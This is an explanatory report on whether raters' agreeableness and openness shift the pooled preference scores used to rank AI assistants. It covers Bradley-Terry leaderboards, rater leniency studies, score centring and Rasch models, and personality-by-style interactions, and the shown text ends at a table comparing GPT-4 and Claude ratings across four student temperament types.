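# Rater personality and the single preference score in evaluating AI assistants

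## How an assistant gets one preference score, and what the Big Five measure

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer requests in ordinary language. Human preference evaluation compares them by asking people, called raters, which answers they like. Researchers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a letter of condolence. Some raters are paid by researchers, and others are ordinary users who click on the better of two answers. A statistical procedure then combines all their judgements into one number per assistant, the pooled score.

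Raters differ in personality, which psychologists often describe with five traits, the Big Five. Two of these traits could plausibly affect how someone judges an assistant. Agreeable people, who are trusting and considerate, may give higher scores. People high in openness, who enjoy novelty and ideas, may want richer or stranger answers than other people do. Testing these guesses requires knowing what goes into a pooled score and what a personality questionnaire measures.

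### From many judgements to one number

The simplest pooled score is the average of all the ratings an assistant's answers receive, each from 1 to 5 points. If three raters give assistant A 5, 4 and 3 points and assistant B 4, 4 and 2, then A averages 4.0 and B about 3.3. One rater's 4 counts the same as another's, even if the first rater often gives 4s and the second almost never does. So if A's answers go mostly to generous raters and B's to strict ones, A gets the higher average even when the answers are equally good.

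Pairwise votes do away with the scale. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. The share of votes that A wins against B is A's win rate against B. Win rates alone make a poor ranking, though, because an assistant that happened to meet weak opponents has a flattering record. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for the opposition. It gives each assistant one strength, s, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths:

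P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

When the strengths are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change them.

Suppose A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, and B beats a third assistant, C, in 60 out of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a difference in strength of about 0.41. If C's strength is set at 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 0.81. The formula then predicts that A will beat C in about 69% of votes, even though no rater has compared them. A leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of assistants without matching every pair thousands of times.

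The prediction can also fail. Say that raters do compare A with C, and the 100 votes split evenly. No set of strengths reproduces all three results. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, and here it puts A about 0.13 above B and B about 0.13 above C. The fitted model then predicts a 53% win rate for A against B and for B against C, when the observed rate was 60% for both. It predicts 57% for A against C, when the observed rate was 50%. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, object to leaderboards because a single strength per assistant forces varied judgements into one ordering and hides the disagreement between groups of raters.

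The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) handle ties with an extension of the formula, the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. To make the fitted strengths easier to read, they convert each one into the points that assistant could expect if it were compared once with every other assistant, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 28 assistants, the maximum is 27.

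### A leaderboard built on votes

Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by pairwise votes. The research group LMSYS launched it in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and a company now runs it. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and learns the models' names only after voting. Votes that visitors cast with the names in view do not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

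LMSYS first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose form changes. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, most language models stay fixed after release, and the site holds the full record of votes, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS therefore switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds a mathematical reason: scores updated after each game never converge to the true strengths, whereas scores fitted to all the games together do, provided that true strengths exist.

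The published numbers still look like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead conventionally means odds of ten to one. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up. On the chess scale, a 7-point lead means the leader is predicted to win about 51% of votes between the two. Its predicted win rate is only about 55% even against the fifteenth-place model, which had 1,493 points, so a ranking can look decisive when preferences are close to even.

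The scores also have sampling error. In another snapshot of its rankings, Arena gives the leader 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, based on 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1,522, plus or minus 5, based on 20,779. The runner-up's range falls entirely within the leader's.

Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and it reweights the data so that a model gains nothing from appearing more often than others, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy (2026). Its scoring software, which the company released as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, can also adjust for the style of an answer. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two terms to the fit to correct for biases in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into contests. In those votes, the left-hand model had an advantage, and so did a model from the same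 company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded the votes of users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. These corrections deal with the answers, their presentation and careless voting. The Bradley-Terry formula contains nothing about the person who votes, so a suspicious rater's vote counts the same as a trusting rater's.

### Five traits and how psychologists measure them

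The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness (being organised and diligent), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry, sadness and other negative emotions). All five are continuous, like height. "An agreeable rater" is shorthand for someone who scores above a point on the scale that the researcher chooses.

*The Swedish Version of the Multidimensional Inventory for Religious/Spiritual Well-Being* describes people high in agreeableness as trusting, sympathetic and cooperative, and says those low in it tend to be cynical, callous and antagonistic. Openness concerns a person's mental life, specifically their curiosity, imagination, feeling for art, and liking for a wide range of ideas and experiences. People low in openness prefer routine and have few artistic interests. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John (2017) renamed the trait Open-Mindedness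 because people outside psychology often take "openness" to mean openness to other people's company, which is closer to extraversion.

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) is a widely used questionnaire with 44 short statements. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), which takes 5 to 10 minutes. *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* reprints the statements and the scoring key. Nine statements measure agreeableness, including "Is generally trusting" and "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone". Ten measure openness, including "Has an active imagination" and "Is curious about many different things". Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, such as "Tends to find fault with others" for agreeableness and "Prefers work that is routine" for openness. The researcher reverses the scores for these statements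 before averaging, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.

The flipped statements guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever one reads. Someone who answers 4 to every statement scores 3.1 on agreeableness, close to the neutral 3, because four of its nine statements are flipped. The same person scores 3.6 on openness, because only two of its ten statements are flipped.

To save raters' time, some researchers use ten-item questionnaires, with two items per trait. By comparison, the BFI-44 has about ten items for openness alone. In one short questionnaire, the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), people rate pairs of adjectives from 1 to 7. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* reproduces the pairs for agreeableness as "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome", and those for openness as "open to new experiences, complex"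 and "conventional, uncreative".

A short inventory gives up some reliability, which is how far a test score reflects a stable trait and not measurement error, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to estimate it is to check how well the items for a trait agree with each other. When the psychologists Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann introduced the TIPI, they found a value of 0.40 for agreeableness and 0.45 for openness. *Post-Traumatic Growth during COVID-19* quotes these figures and reports very similar ones of its own. In *The Moderating Role of Personality* the two agreeableness items were only weakly correlated, at 0.26. (A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 for no such relation.) The standard formula for the reliability of k items with an average correlation r is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.41 for two items and a correlation of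 0.26. Nine items with the same average correlation would reach 0.76, so much of the advantage of a long inventory comes from its length.

A short test can still be useful when its two items for a trait agree poorly, because its designers pick items that cover different sides of a broad trait. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* argues that for so short a test one might set this statistic aside and look at whether the scores match outside evidence. Another check is to give the same people the questionnaire twice. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.77 between two sittings of the BFI-44, five to six weeks apart, with agreeableness the lowest. For the TIPI it cites 0.62 to 0.77 over six weeks, with openness the lowest. The short form comes closer to the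 long one on this check than on item agreement, but anyone who sorts individual raters by a two-item score should still expect to misplace many of them.

Studies of raters also report variance explained, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that other variables, such as personality traits, can predict. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation. If agreeableness had a correlation of 0.3 with the scores raters give, it would explain 9% of the variance in those scores.

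### The four parts of a score

With both measurements in hand, one can write down where personality might enter. Any score that a rater gives an assistant splits into four parts:

score = the assistant's general quality + the rater's rating level + the rater's particular liking for this assistant + noise

General quality is the assistant's average appeal to a given group of raters. It does not measure correctness, and a different group could produce a different value. Rating level is how far a rater scores above or below the average, regardless of the answer. Particular liking is a rater's consistent preference for or against an assistant after accounting for general quality and rating level. It averages zero across raters by definition, because any liking they all share is part of general quality. Noise covers the rater's mood, mistakes and chance differences in the requests.

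Take one generous and one strict rater, with opposite tastes, and leave out the noise:

| Rater and assistant | General quality | Rating level | Particular liking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater, A | 3.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| Generous rater, B | 3.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 4.3 |
| Strict rater, A | 3.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 3.7 |
| Strict rater, B | 3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 2.5 |

A averages 3.8 and B 3.4, yet the generous rater prefers B. A pairwise vote removes the rater's rating level, because it is the same for both answers and cancels when we subtract B's score from A's. Differences in general quality, the rater's liking and noise still affect the vote. The Bradley-Terry model represents the difference in general quality as a difference in strength and treats the rest as chance.

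If agreeable people score everything higher, agreeableness affects the rating level. This can raise averages but cannot change a vote. If raters high in openness like imaginative answers more than other raters do, the effect is on particular liking, and it depends on both the rater's openness and how imaginative the answer is. This kind of effect can change votes, and if it is large enough, two groups of raters will rank the same two assistants in opposite order.

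The similarity effect, a liking for assistants that resemble oneself, also enters through particular liking, but it depends on the distance between the rater's personality and the assistant's. Part of the effect can end up in general quality. If most raters have middling trait scores, an assistant with a middling manner is close to more of them than an extreme one is, which raises its average score.

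Researchers can separate a rater's level from an assistant's quality only if each rater scores several assistants. To separate liking from noise, they also need the same rater to judge the same assistant more than once, since a single surprising 5 could come from either.

The similarity effect involves two personalities that are easy to confuse, the rater's and the assistant's. The rater's is a set of traits that a questionnaire measures. The assistant's expressed personality is the impression its wording makes on a reader, such as warm, curt, playful or dry, and a developer can change it with an instruction. In common usage, "personality" often means the second. For example, Petrova and colleagues list a model's personality, along with its language and tone, under communication style. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape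 Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, to keep the two separate. Raters first filled in a ten-item questionnaire about themselves, then used sliders to adjust nine features of an assistant's style, including friendliness and authoritativeness, until they had the answer they liked best.

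## Do agreeable raters give higher scores to everything?

Agreeableness could affect a pooled score most simply through a rater's rating level, meaning how generously they score overall. Psychologists who study job appraisals call a high rating level leniency and a low one severity. Raters differ in their rating levels. In 1995 Kane and colleagues studied performance ratings in three groups (police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses) and attributed more than a quarter of the variance to leniency and severity, according to McNeal's *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency* (2019).

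A rater who gives five assistants an average of 4.5 may be lenient, or may have used five good assistants. Some researchers have compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale, but as McNeal points out, this assumes that the people rated are average performers. A better method is to compare each score with the scores that other raters gave the same thing. If a rater is usually half a point above the others, their rating level is +0.5. This method works only when several raters judge the same things, and much of the evidence on agreeableness doesn't meet that condition.

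### Rating a conversation with a chatbot

For *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022), Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues built a personality test into an experimental conversational agent. The agent offered to tell users about a party it had been to "in the cloud". Users who accepted got a fixed story that included questions. Two questions measured agreeableness by asking whether the user was good at sympathising with other people's feelings and whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad. Four others measured extraversion. The researchers scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 and averaged the scores for each trait. After the whole conversation, the agent asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

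Of the 760 users who got the offer, 532 accepted it. Only 307 users left a rating, and 233 of these had heard at least part of the story. The researchers dropped people whose replies they could not interpret, which left 195. Among these, the rating rose by 0.316 points for each point of agreeableness, so the most agreeable users (score 2) would rate a conversation about 0.6 points higher than the least agreeable (score 0). If agreeableness made no difference, chance would produce a slope this far from zero about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). The slope for extraversion was 0.215 (p = 0.098). Together the two traits explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings.

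Two questions can measure a trait only roughly. In a separate pilot with 96 people, the story's reliability for agreeableness was 0.42, compared with 0.84 for a conventional eight-item questionnaire. Such measurement error usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the standard correction divides the explained variance by the test's reliability. Even if agreeableness accounted for all of the 4.5%, the corrected figure would be only about 11%.

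The sample was also selective. Users who accepted the story gave an average rating of 3.63, and those who declined gave 3.00. Papangelis and colleagues suggest that agreeable people were more likely to accept, which is plausible but untested, because people who declined never got the agreeableness questions. Some may have declined because the conversation was already going badly. People who accepted were also more likely to leave a rating (44% did, against 32% of those who declined), which raised the overall average slightly, to 3.48. It would have been 3.44 if both groups had rated equally often.

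A bigger difficulty is that every user had a different conversation. An agreeable person who plays along with a clumsy chatbot may have a better conversation and then rate it fairly. Papangelis and colleagues think it more likely that agreeable people simply give higher ratings, but they concede that they would have to read the conversations to find out. Each user gave only one rating, so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

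An earlier experiment that they cite, by Krämer, Gratch and a co-author, comes closer to answering this question. The chatbot used the same five pre-recorded sentences with every participant, and extraversion and agreeableness predicted people's evaluations better than the chatbot's behaviour did. Since everyone heard the same words, differences in the quality of the conversations are less likely to explain this result. But five sentences give a rater little to judge, so personality may have influenced the evaluations more than it would after a long exchange with a modern assistant.

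### Nearly a million film ratings

A person's rating level is much clearer from hundreds of ratings than from one. *Exploring the Value of Personality in Predicting Rating Behaviors* (Karumur, Nguyen and Konstan, 2016) used 985,918 ratings from 1,840 users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films. Each user had rated more than 500 films on average, on a five-star scale with half-star steps. The users had also filled in a questionnaire based on the ten-item TIPI.

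For each trait, the researchers compared users at the two extremes. For agreeableness, 203 users scored 6 or more out of 7, and 65 scored 2 or less. They also sorted the films into 102 categories by genre, popularity and usual rating, such as popular adventure films that most people rate highly. With five traits, this came to 510 tests, so they used a stricter threshold for significance to guard against chance findings. Eight differences met it, all of them for agreeableness. In those categories, highly agreeable users gave 0.4 to 0.6 stars more than the least agreeable users.

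Across all films, agreeable users gave ratings 0.08 stars higher, a statistically significant difference that the researchers themselves call too small. This is the relevant figure for rating level, because a generous rater should be generous to every kind of film. In the abstract, the researchers report a difference of at least 0.5 stars without mentioning that it applies only to some categories. The eight larger differences were in adventure, animation, children's, fantasy and romance films, and seven of them were in films that most people rate highly. That looks more like a preference for certain films than general generosity.

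The larger differences are probably exaggerated too. Their margins of error were about 0.1 stars, and the threshold was so strict that a difference had to be around 0.4 stars to pass it. Categories where chance had inflated the difference were therefore more likely to pass, while a true difference of 0.2 stars would usually have been missed.

Some of the 0.08-star difference may come from film choice rather than rating level. MovieLens users choose what to watch, and agreeable people may be better at choosing films they will enjoy. The difference is also between people at the two ends of the agreeableness scale, so two people with more ordinary scores would probably differ by less. For comparison, Karumur and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes to a website's interface moved ratings by 0.23 stars, almost three times as much.

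Openness made no detectable difference to how many stars people gave in any of the 102 categories. The researchers compared 730 users high in openness with 119 users low in it, and they had to count anyone with a score of 3.5 or less as low to find even that many. The result makes a large effect of openness on rating level unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

### Rating colleagues

Most research on lenient raters concerns job performance. *Does Rater Personality Matter?* (Harari, Rudolph and Laginess, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 21 such studies. McNeal reports the correlations it found between raters' traits and the ratings they gave: 0.25 for agreeableness, 0.12 for extraversion and for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), and 0.10 for conscientiousness. Openness had no effect, according to an announcement of the study that Lab Manager (2014) reprinted. Agreeableness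 therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in ratings. *Personality and rater bias* (Diaz, 2024) gives the meta-analysis's range for all five traits together as 6% to 22%.

These correlations have the same weakness as the chatbot ratings, because managers usually rate their own staff and not each other's. If agreeable managers get better work out of people, they will give higher ratings without being lenient. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, dealt with this by having several people rate the same colleague. In their study, 72 employees of a Hong Kong estate agency rated each other's customer service on 16 statements. The researchers measured each person's leniency as how far their ratings were above the average that others gave the same colleagues.

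Leniency correlated with agreeableness (0.24), extraversion (0.31) and conscientiousness (0.24). Its correlation with openness (0.13) was not significant. The correlation with agreeableness was only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.45, and it disappeared when Cheng and colleagues put all five traits into one regression with gender and rank. Another analysis modelled the ratings themselves and allowed for how well each rated colleague performed. In that analysis, extraversion and conscientiousness still predicted the ratings but agreeableness did not.

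The study was too small and noisy for this to be strong evidence against an effect. The agreeableness scale had a reliability of only 0.49. The benchmark was also unreliable, since raters hardly agreed at all about colleagues whom only three people had rated. Agreeable people in the sample also tended to be more conscientious (a correlation of 0.34), so a simple correlation between agreeableness and scores may partly reflect the effect of another trait.

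Randall and Sharples found a much stronger effect in *The impact of rater agreeableness and rating context*. They gave 230 government employees the same written report of a manager's poor performance, so differences in the work could not explain differences in the ratings. They told 210 of them to expect to give the manager feedback face to face. In this group, agreeable people gave much higher ratings. Agreeableness accounted for 39% of the variance that the experiment's other factors left unexplained.

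The remaining 20 participants, the control group, did not expect to meet the manager, and their agreeableness had no significant correlation with their ratings. Randall and Sharples conclude that agreeable people were probably trying to avoid conflict. The control group supports this only weakly, because with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. In the meta-analysis, though, personality mattered much less when raters had to justify their ratings, according to Lab Manager. McNeal also describes a 2016 study by Bernardin and colleagues in which agreeable raters were more lenient only when they did not have to discuss the ratings with the person concerned, nearly the opposite of what Randall and Sharples found.

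If agreeable raters are lenient mainly to avoid conflict, the effect should be weaker when they rate AI assistants. Someone who scores an answer on a web page won't have to work with the assistant afterwards or face an upset reaction. The chatbot that told the party story may be a partial exception, since it asked users directly for the rating.

### Attitudes to AI and ratings of language models

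Agreeable people also seem to think better of AI in general. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) gave 298 Americans the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 12 statements about AI, half of them positive and half negative. After allowing for age, gender and the other four traits, people one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) higher in agreeableness were 0.29 standard deviations more favourable to AI. The corresponding figure for openness was 0.09. When the researchers also allowed for belief in conspiracies and three darker traits, such as narcissism, the figures were 0.27 for agreeableness and 0.11 for openness, and the openness result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

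The participants didn't read or score any answers, so their attitudes to AI are not ratings of quality. Someone who welcomes AI may still find a particular answer useless, and high hopes might make them harder to please. If a favourable attitude does carry over into ratings, it should raise the scores of all AI assistants by a similar amount. In a study that compares only AI assistants, this would look the same as a high rating level.

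People rate current language models so highly that an agreeable rater can't score them much above the average. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people chat with one of six models and then answer questions from an AI interviewer. In the 1,206 sessions that the researchers kept, the average rating was 4.58 out of 5, so even a rater who gives nothing but fives is only 0.42 points above it. The same people's general opinions of the model, described in their own words, were less favorable, averaging 1.97 on a scale where 1 is bad, 2 is mediocre and 3 is good.

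Liu and colleagues did not measure personality, but *Vibe Check* (2025) had Big Five scores for its 150 participants, who rated language-model agents on scales such as pleasant to unpleasant and competent to incompetent. The clearest test of rating level would give every rater the same set of answers and correlate each person's average score with their agreeableness. The larger bodies of evidence, on films, colleagues and an older chatbot, are only indirect evidence of what such a test would find. They suggest that agreeableness has a small positive effect and openness has little or none.

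### When rating level cancels out

Whether this affects a pooled score depends on which raters score which assistants. Rating level cancels in a pairwise vote, as the previous section explained, so it cannot affect a leaderboard such as Arena. It also cancels in the difference between two scores when the same rater scores both A and B. If a generous rater gives 4.6 and 4.2 and a strict one gives 3.4 and 3.0, both put A ahead by 0.4. The same holds for averages across any number of raters, as long as each scores both assistants. A panel of only agreeable people would give both assistants higher averages but the same gap.

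A rater's generosity fully cancels out when two scores are compared only if the scale has enough room at the top. A generous rater who wants to give A 5.3 and B 4.9 has to give both a 5, and A's lead disappears. This can shrink a lead but not reverse it, and it probably happens often when the average score is as high as 4.58. A pairwise vote avoids the problem because the rater can still choose between two answers that both deserve a 5.

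Some raters' habit of scoring everything higher does not cancel out when different people rate the two assistants. Suppose A and B are equally good and other raters would give either of them 3.8, but agreeable raters add 0.5 points to everything. If 70% of A's raters are agreeable, its average is 3.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 4.15. If only 40% of B's are, its average is 3.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.00. A then leads by 0.15 only because more of its raters are agreeable. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would make this false lead look more convincing, because the margin of error would shrink while the lead stayed at 0.15.

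A difference of 0.15 can be enough to change a ranking. In the study by Liu and colleagues, five of the six models had average ratings within 0.15 of each other, between 4.56 and 4.71.

The false lead equals the extra points that agreeable raters give, multiplied by the difference in their share of the two groups. Both numbers in the example are fairly high. An extra 0.5 points is close to the 0.6 that separated the most and least agreeable chatbot users. With the 0.08 from MovieLens, the same groups of raters would produce a false lead of only 0.024 points. A difference of 30 percentage points between the groups would also be unusual, unless the assistants attract different kinds of people or one company gets its ratings mainly from fans.

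Liu and colleagues assigned raters to models at random, with roughly 200 sessions per model, which makes large differences between the groups unlikely. If half of all raters are agreeable, their share would typically differ between two such groups by about 5 percentage points. Even if agreeable raters gave scores 0.5 points higher, one model's false lead over the other would typically be only about 0.025 points. But the researchers collected 1,989 sessions and discarded almost 40% of them as incomplete or of poor quality. If impatient people gave up on one model more often than on another, the groups could have become unequal despite the random assignment.

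### Centring each rater's scores

Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can remove differences in rating level afterwards by centring, which means subtracting each rater's average from all of that rater's scores. Each score then shows only how an assistant did compared with the others the same person rated. Centring removes differences in level whatever their cause, so researchers don't need to know anyone's personality.

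Suppose three assistants are equally good and each deserves a score of 3.8. Generous raters, who add 0.5 points, score A and C, while other raters score B and C. The raw averages are 4.3 for A, 3.8 for B, and 4.05 for C, which has equal numbers of both kinds of rater. After centring each rater's scores on that rater's own average, every score is 0 and the three assistants are tied.

However, centring removes information about how satisfied people are. A rater who gives two assistants 5 and 5 and a rater who gives them 1 and 1 both end up with 0 and 0. The second rater may be a harsh marker, or may have found both assistants useless, and the centred scores are the same either way. A company that wants to know whether its users are happier than last year needs the original scores. Centring also doesn't work when each person has rated only one assistant, because subtracting a person's average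 from their only score always gives 0, so it could not have corrected the chatbot ratings that Papangelis and colleagues collected.

Centring can even introduce an error when raters score different assistants. Suppose A, B and C deserve 4, 3 and 1, and two raters score them accurately. The first rates A and B, and centring turns 4 and 3 into +0.5 and −0.5. The second rates B and C, and centring turns 3 and 1 into +1 and −1. B's average is now +0.25 and A's is +0.5, so A's lead has shrunk from 1 point to 0.25 because B was also compared with the much worse C.

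The solution is to estimate the raters' levels and the assistants' quality at the same time. The two raters' original scores show that A is 1 point better than B and that B is 2 points better than C, and a model that fits all the scores together can recover both differences. One such model, the many-facet Rasch model, comes from educational and psychological testing. In its simplest form, it says:

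log(P(score of c + 1)/P(score of c)) = quality − severity − threshold

For c = 4, the left-hand side is the log odds of a 5 rather than a 4. These odds rise with the quality of the answer and fall with the severity of the rater. The threshold allows some steps on the scale, such as the step from 4 to 5, to be harder than others. If one rater's severity is one unit lower than another's, the odds of the higher score are about 2.7 times as high at every step. Because the model uses odds instead of points, it also works better for raters who score near the top of the scale.

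*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a version of this model to ratings of summaries, with an extra term for the aspect the rater is scoring. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the model on 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. Nobody could have rated every comment, but 70 of them had more than 200 ratings each and served as the basis for a common scale. A study of AI assistants could do the same by asking every rater to score a few of the same answers.

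The model assumes that a rater is equally severe towards everything. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the raters, the questions or the idea of what is being measured, rather than adjusting the model to hide it. When they used language models as raters, for example, severity depended on which group of people a comment was about. A human rater who is generous to playful answers and strict with dry ones would break the assumption in the same way, and no single correction for rating level could fix that.

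## Do agreeableness and openness change which answer a rater prefers?

Suppose two raters score the same two replies, one gentle and one blunt, to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. A rater who is generally more generous scores both replies higher by the same amount, so the gap between the scores stays the same. If agreeableness changes that gap, it changes the rater's preference. Statisticians call this an interaction between trait and answer, because the effect of the trait depends on which answer the rater is scoring.

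### Bigger leads and reversed ones

A simple formula separates a mild preference difference from a reversal. Let z be a rater's trait score, in standard deviations above or below the average. Then:

A's lead over B = d + b × z

Here d is A's lead with an average rater, and b is how much the lead changes for each standard deviation of the trait. If b is zero, the trait has no effect on preference.

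Suppose answer A leads by 0.4 points with an average rater and b is 0.1, so the lead changes by 0.1 points for each standard deviation in the trait. A rater two standard deviations above average puts A ahead by 0.6 points, and a rater two below puts it ahead by 0.2, so both still prefer A. The lead would disappear only for a rater four standard deviations below average, and almost no one scores that low.

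If b is 0.3 instead, the lead falls to zero at 1.33 standard deviations below the average. If trait scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of raters are below that point and prefer B, the reverse of the average rater's preference.

When two assistants are nearly equal, a weak trait effect is enough to reverse their order. With a lead of 0.05 and b at 0.1, 31% of raters would prefer B. The top two models on Arena's November leaderboard were about this close. If a trait moved votes between them by two percentage points per standard deviation, roughly three raters in ten would put them in the opposite order. So a reversal between two close assistants doesn't show that personality matters much, and it is also the kind most likely to appear by chance.

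*Vibe Check* summarises an experiment by Völkel and Kaya in which users' agreeableness changed the size of their preference for agreeable chatbots without reversing it. Agreeable users particularly liked a highly agreeable chatbot, but most users disliked disagreeable chatbots, whatever their own agreeableness score. The agreeable users' stronger liking could also be a similarity effect, since they shared the trait with the chatbot.

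### Ten people and nine style sliders

The slider experiment by Chevi and colleagues bears most directly on agreeableness and openness. They began with three public collections of pairwise votes and kept between 1,069 and 1,472 votes on open-ended questions from each. Software measured nine style features in every answer. In two collections, voters favoured richer answers, meaning those with more nouns, adjectives and conjunctions. In the third, richness made no clear difference, but voters favoured difficult vocabulary, among other things, and slightly disliked an authoritative tone.

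The collections contain no information about the voters' personalities. Chevi and colleagues recruited ten people in the UK to look for an effect of personality. All were between 20 and 30, spoke English as their main language and used language models every day.

The language model GPT-4o mini wrote a plain answer to each of three questions, and the researchers had each answer rewritten in styles that varied nine features, each with three levels. Figurativeness, for example, went from no figurative language to elaborate metaphors, complexity from words that a twelve-year-old knows to words for university graduates, and authoritativeness from tentative words like "maybe" to assertive ones like "must". The other six features were richness, formatting, friendliness, interactiveness (such as asking the user questions), persuasiveness and use of the active voice. The possible combinations give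 19,683 versions of each answer, or 59,049 in total.

Nobody could read that many, so participants changed one feature at a time, moving its slider through three positions while the other eight stayed fixed. They chose the version they liked best and went on to the next slider. Over many rounds, the answer should move towards the person's favourite style. The sliders were unlabelled, so participants could not pick "friendly" just because it sounded good.

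Each person made 60 choices, for a total of 600. After filtering, 162 remained, or about 16 per person. The researchers ran a separate regression for each trait to predict which of two versions a person would choose. The predictors were the differences between the versions on the nine features, and those differences multiplied by the person's trait score (the interactions). Because the data are choices and not scores, how high a person tends to rate cancels out.

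More open users favoured answers that were more figurative, more complex and more authoritative. This fits the guess that people high in openness want richer or stranger language. More agreeable users favoured answers that were less figurative and more authoritative. Users as a whole favoured friendly answers, but Chevi and colleagues do not list friendliness among the features that agreeable users favoured more than others did, contrary to what one might guess about agreeable people.

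The main weakness is that the study had only ten participants. Each person's 16 or so choices give a good picture of that person's taste, but they all share one openness score. Testing whether open people in general like metaphors therefore requires comparing participants with each other, and a correlation across ten people has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant. The regression treated the 162 choices as if each came from a different person.

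The number of tests is a second problem. Chevi and colleagues tested six traits, the Big Five and trust in language models, against nine features each, for a total of 54 tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three significant results.

Of the 54 tests, 17 gave significant results, far more than chance would normally produce in that many tests. The rest could arise because the regression treats each choice as if it came from a different person. Suppose that two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, because people are fairly consistent in their tastes. With an average of 16.2 choices per person, the usual formula for grouped data gives a variance of 1 + (16.2 − 1) × 0.2, or about four times what the regression assumes. The true margins of error would then be twice as wide as the calculated ones, and about a third of the tests, or 18, would look significant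 by chance. The 0.2 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that ordinary consistency could produce this many significant results even if personality had no effect.

Raters' taste for figurative language rose with openness and neuroticism and fell with agreeableness, extraversion and trust. Among ten people, one or two who love metaphors could produce all five results if they had the right mix of traits. The separate regressions also give no clear prediction for someone who is both agreeable and open, since agreeableness predicts a weaker taste for metaphors and openness a stronger one. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary and ask readers to treat the findings with caution.

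Even if the results held up, they might rarely affect a vote between two real assistants, because usually neither answer would contain a metaphor for the rater to like or dislike. Answers in the three public collections averaged about 1.0 for figurativeness on a scale from 1 to 3, with very little variation.

### GPT-4 and Claude with four types of student

In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared whole assistants and found what looks like a reversal that a pooled score had hidden. They selected 32 university students, eight from each of the four types in the Keirsey Temperament Sorter questionnaire. The questionnaire describes Rationals as analytical and strategic, Idealists as imaginative and driven by values, Guardians as responsible and attentive to detail, and Artisans as adaptable and quick to act. Within each type, four students used GPT-4 and four used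 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a web page that did not reveal the model.

Every student did four tasks with the assigned model. They answered questions about a table of 500 loans, wrote poems, improved an email to a professor, and identified a lost city from a few clues. A task took 11.2 minutes and 4.8 prompts on average. After each task, the student rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

The pooled averages were almost identical, at 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude. The types seemed to disagree, though. These are the averages for each type, calculated from the task averages in the paper's appendix, which differ slightly from the figures in its main text:

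| Type | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationals | 4.31 | 3.56 | +0.75 |
| Guardians | 3.81 | 3.63 | +0.19 |
| Artisans | 3.69 | 3.56 | +0.13 |
| Idealists | 3.63 | 4.38 | −0.75 |

Yunusov and colleagues report the two large gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It is 1.31 for Rationals and 1.44 for Idealists, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large.

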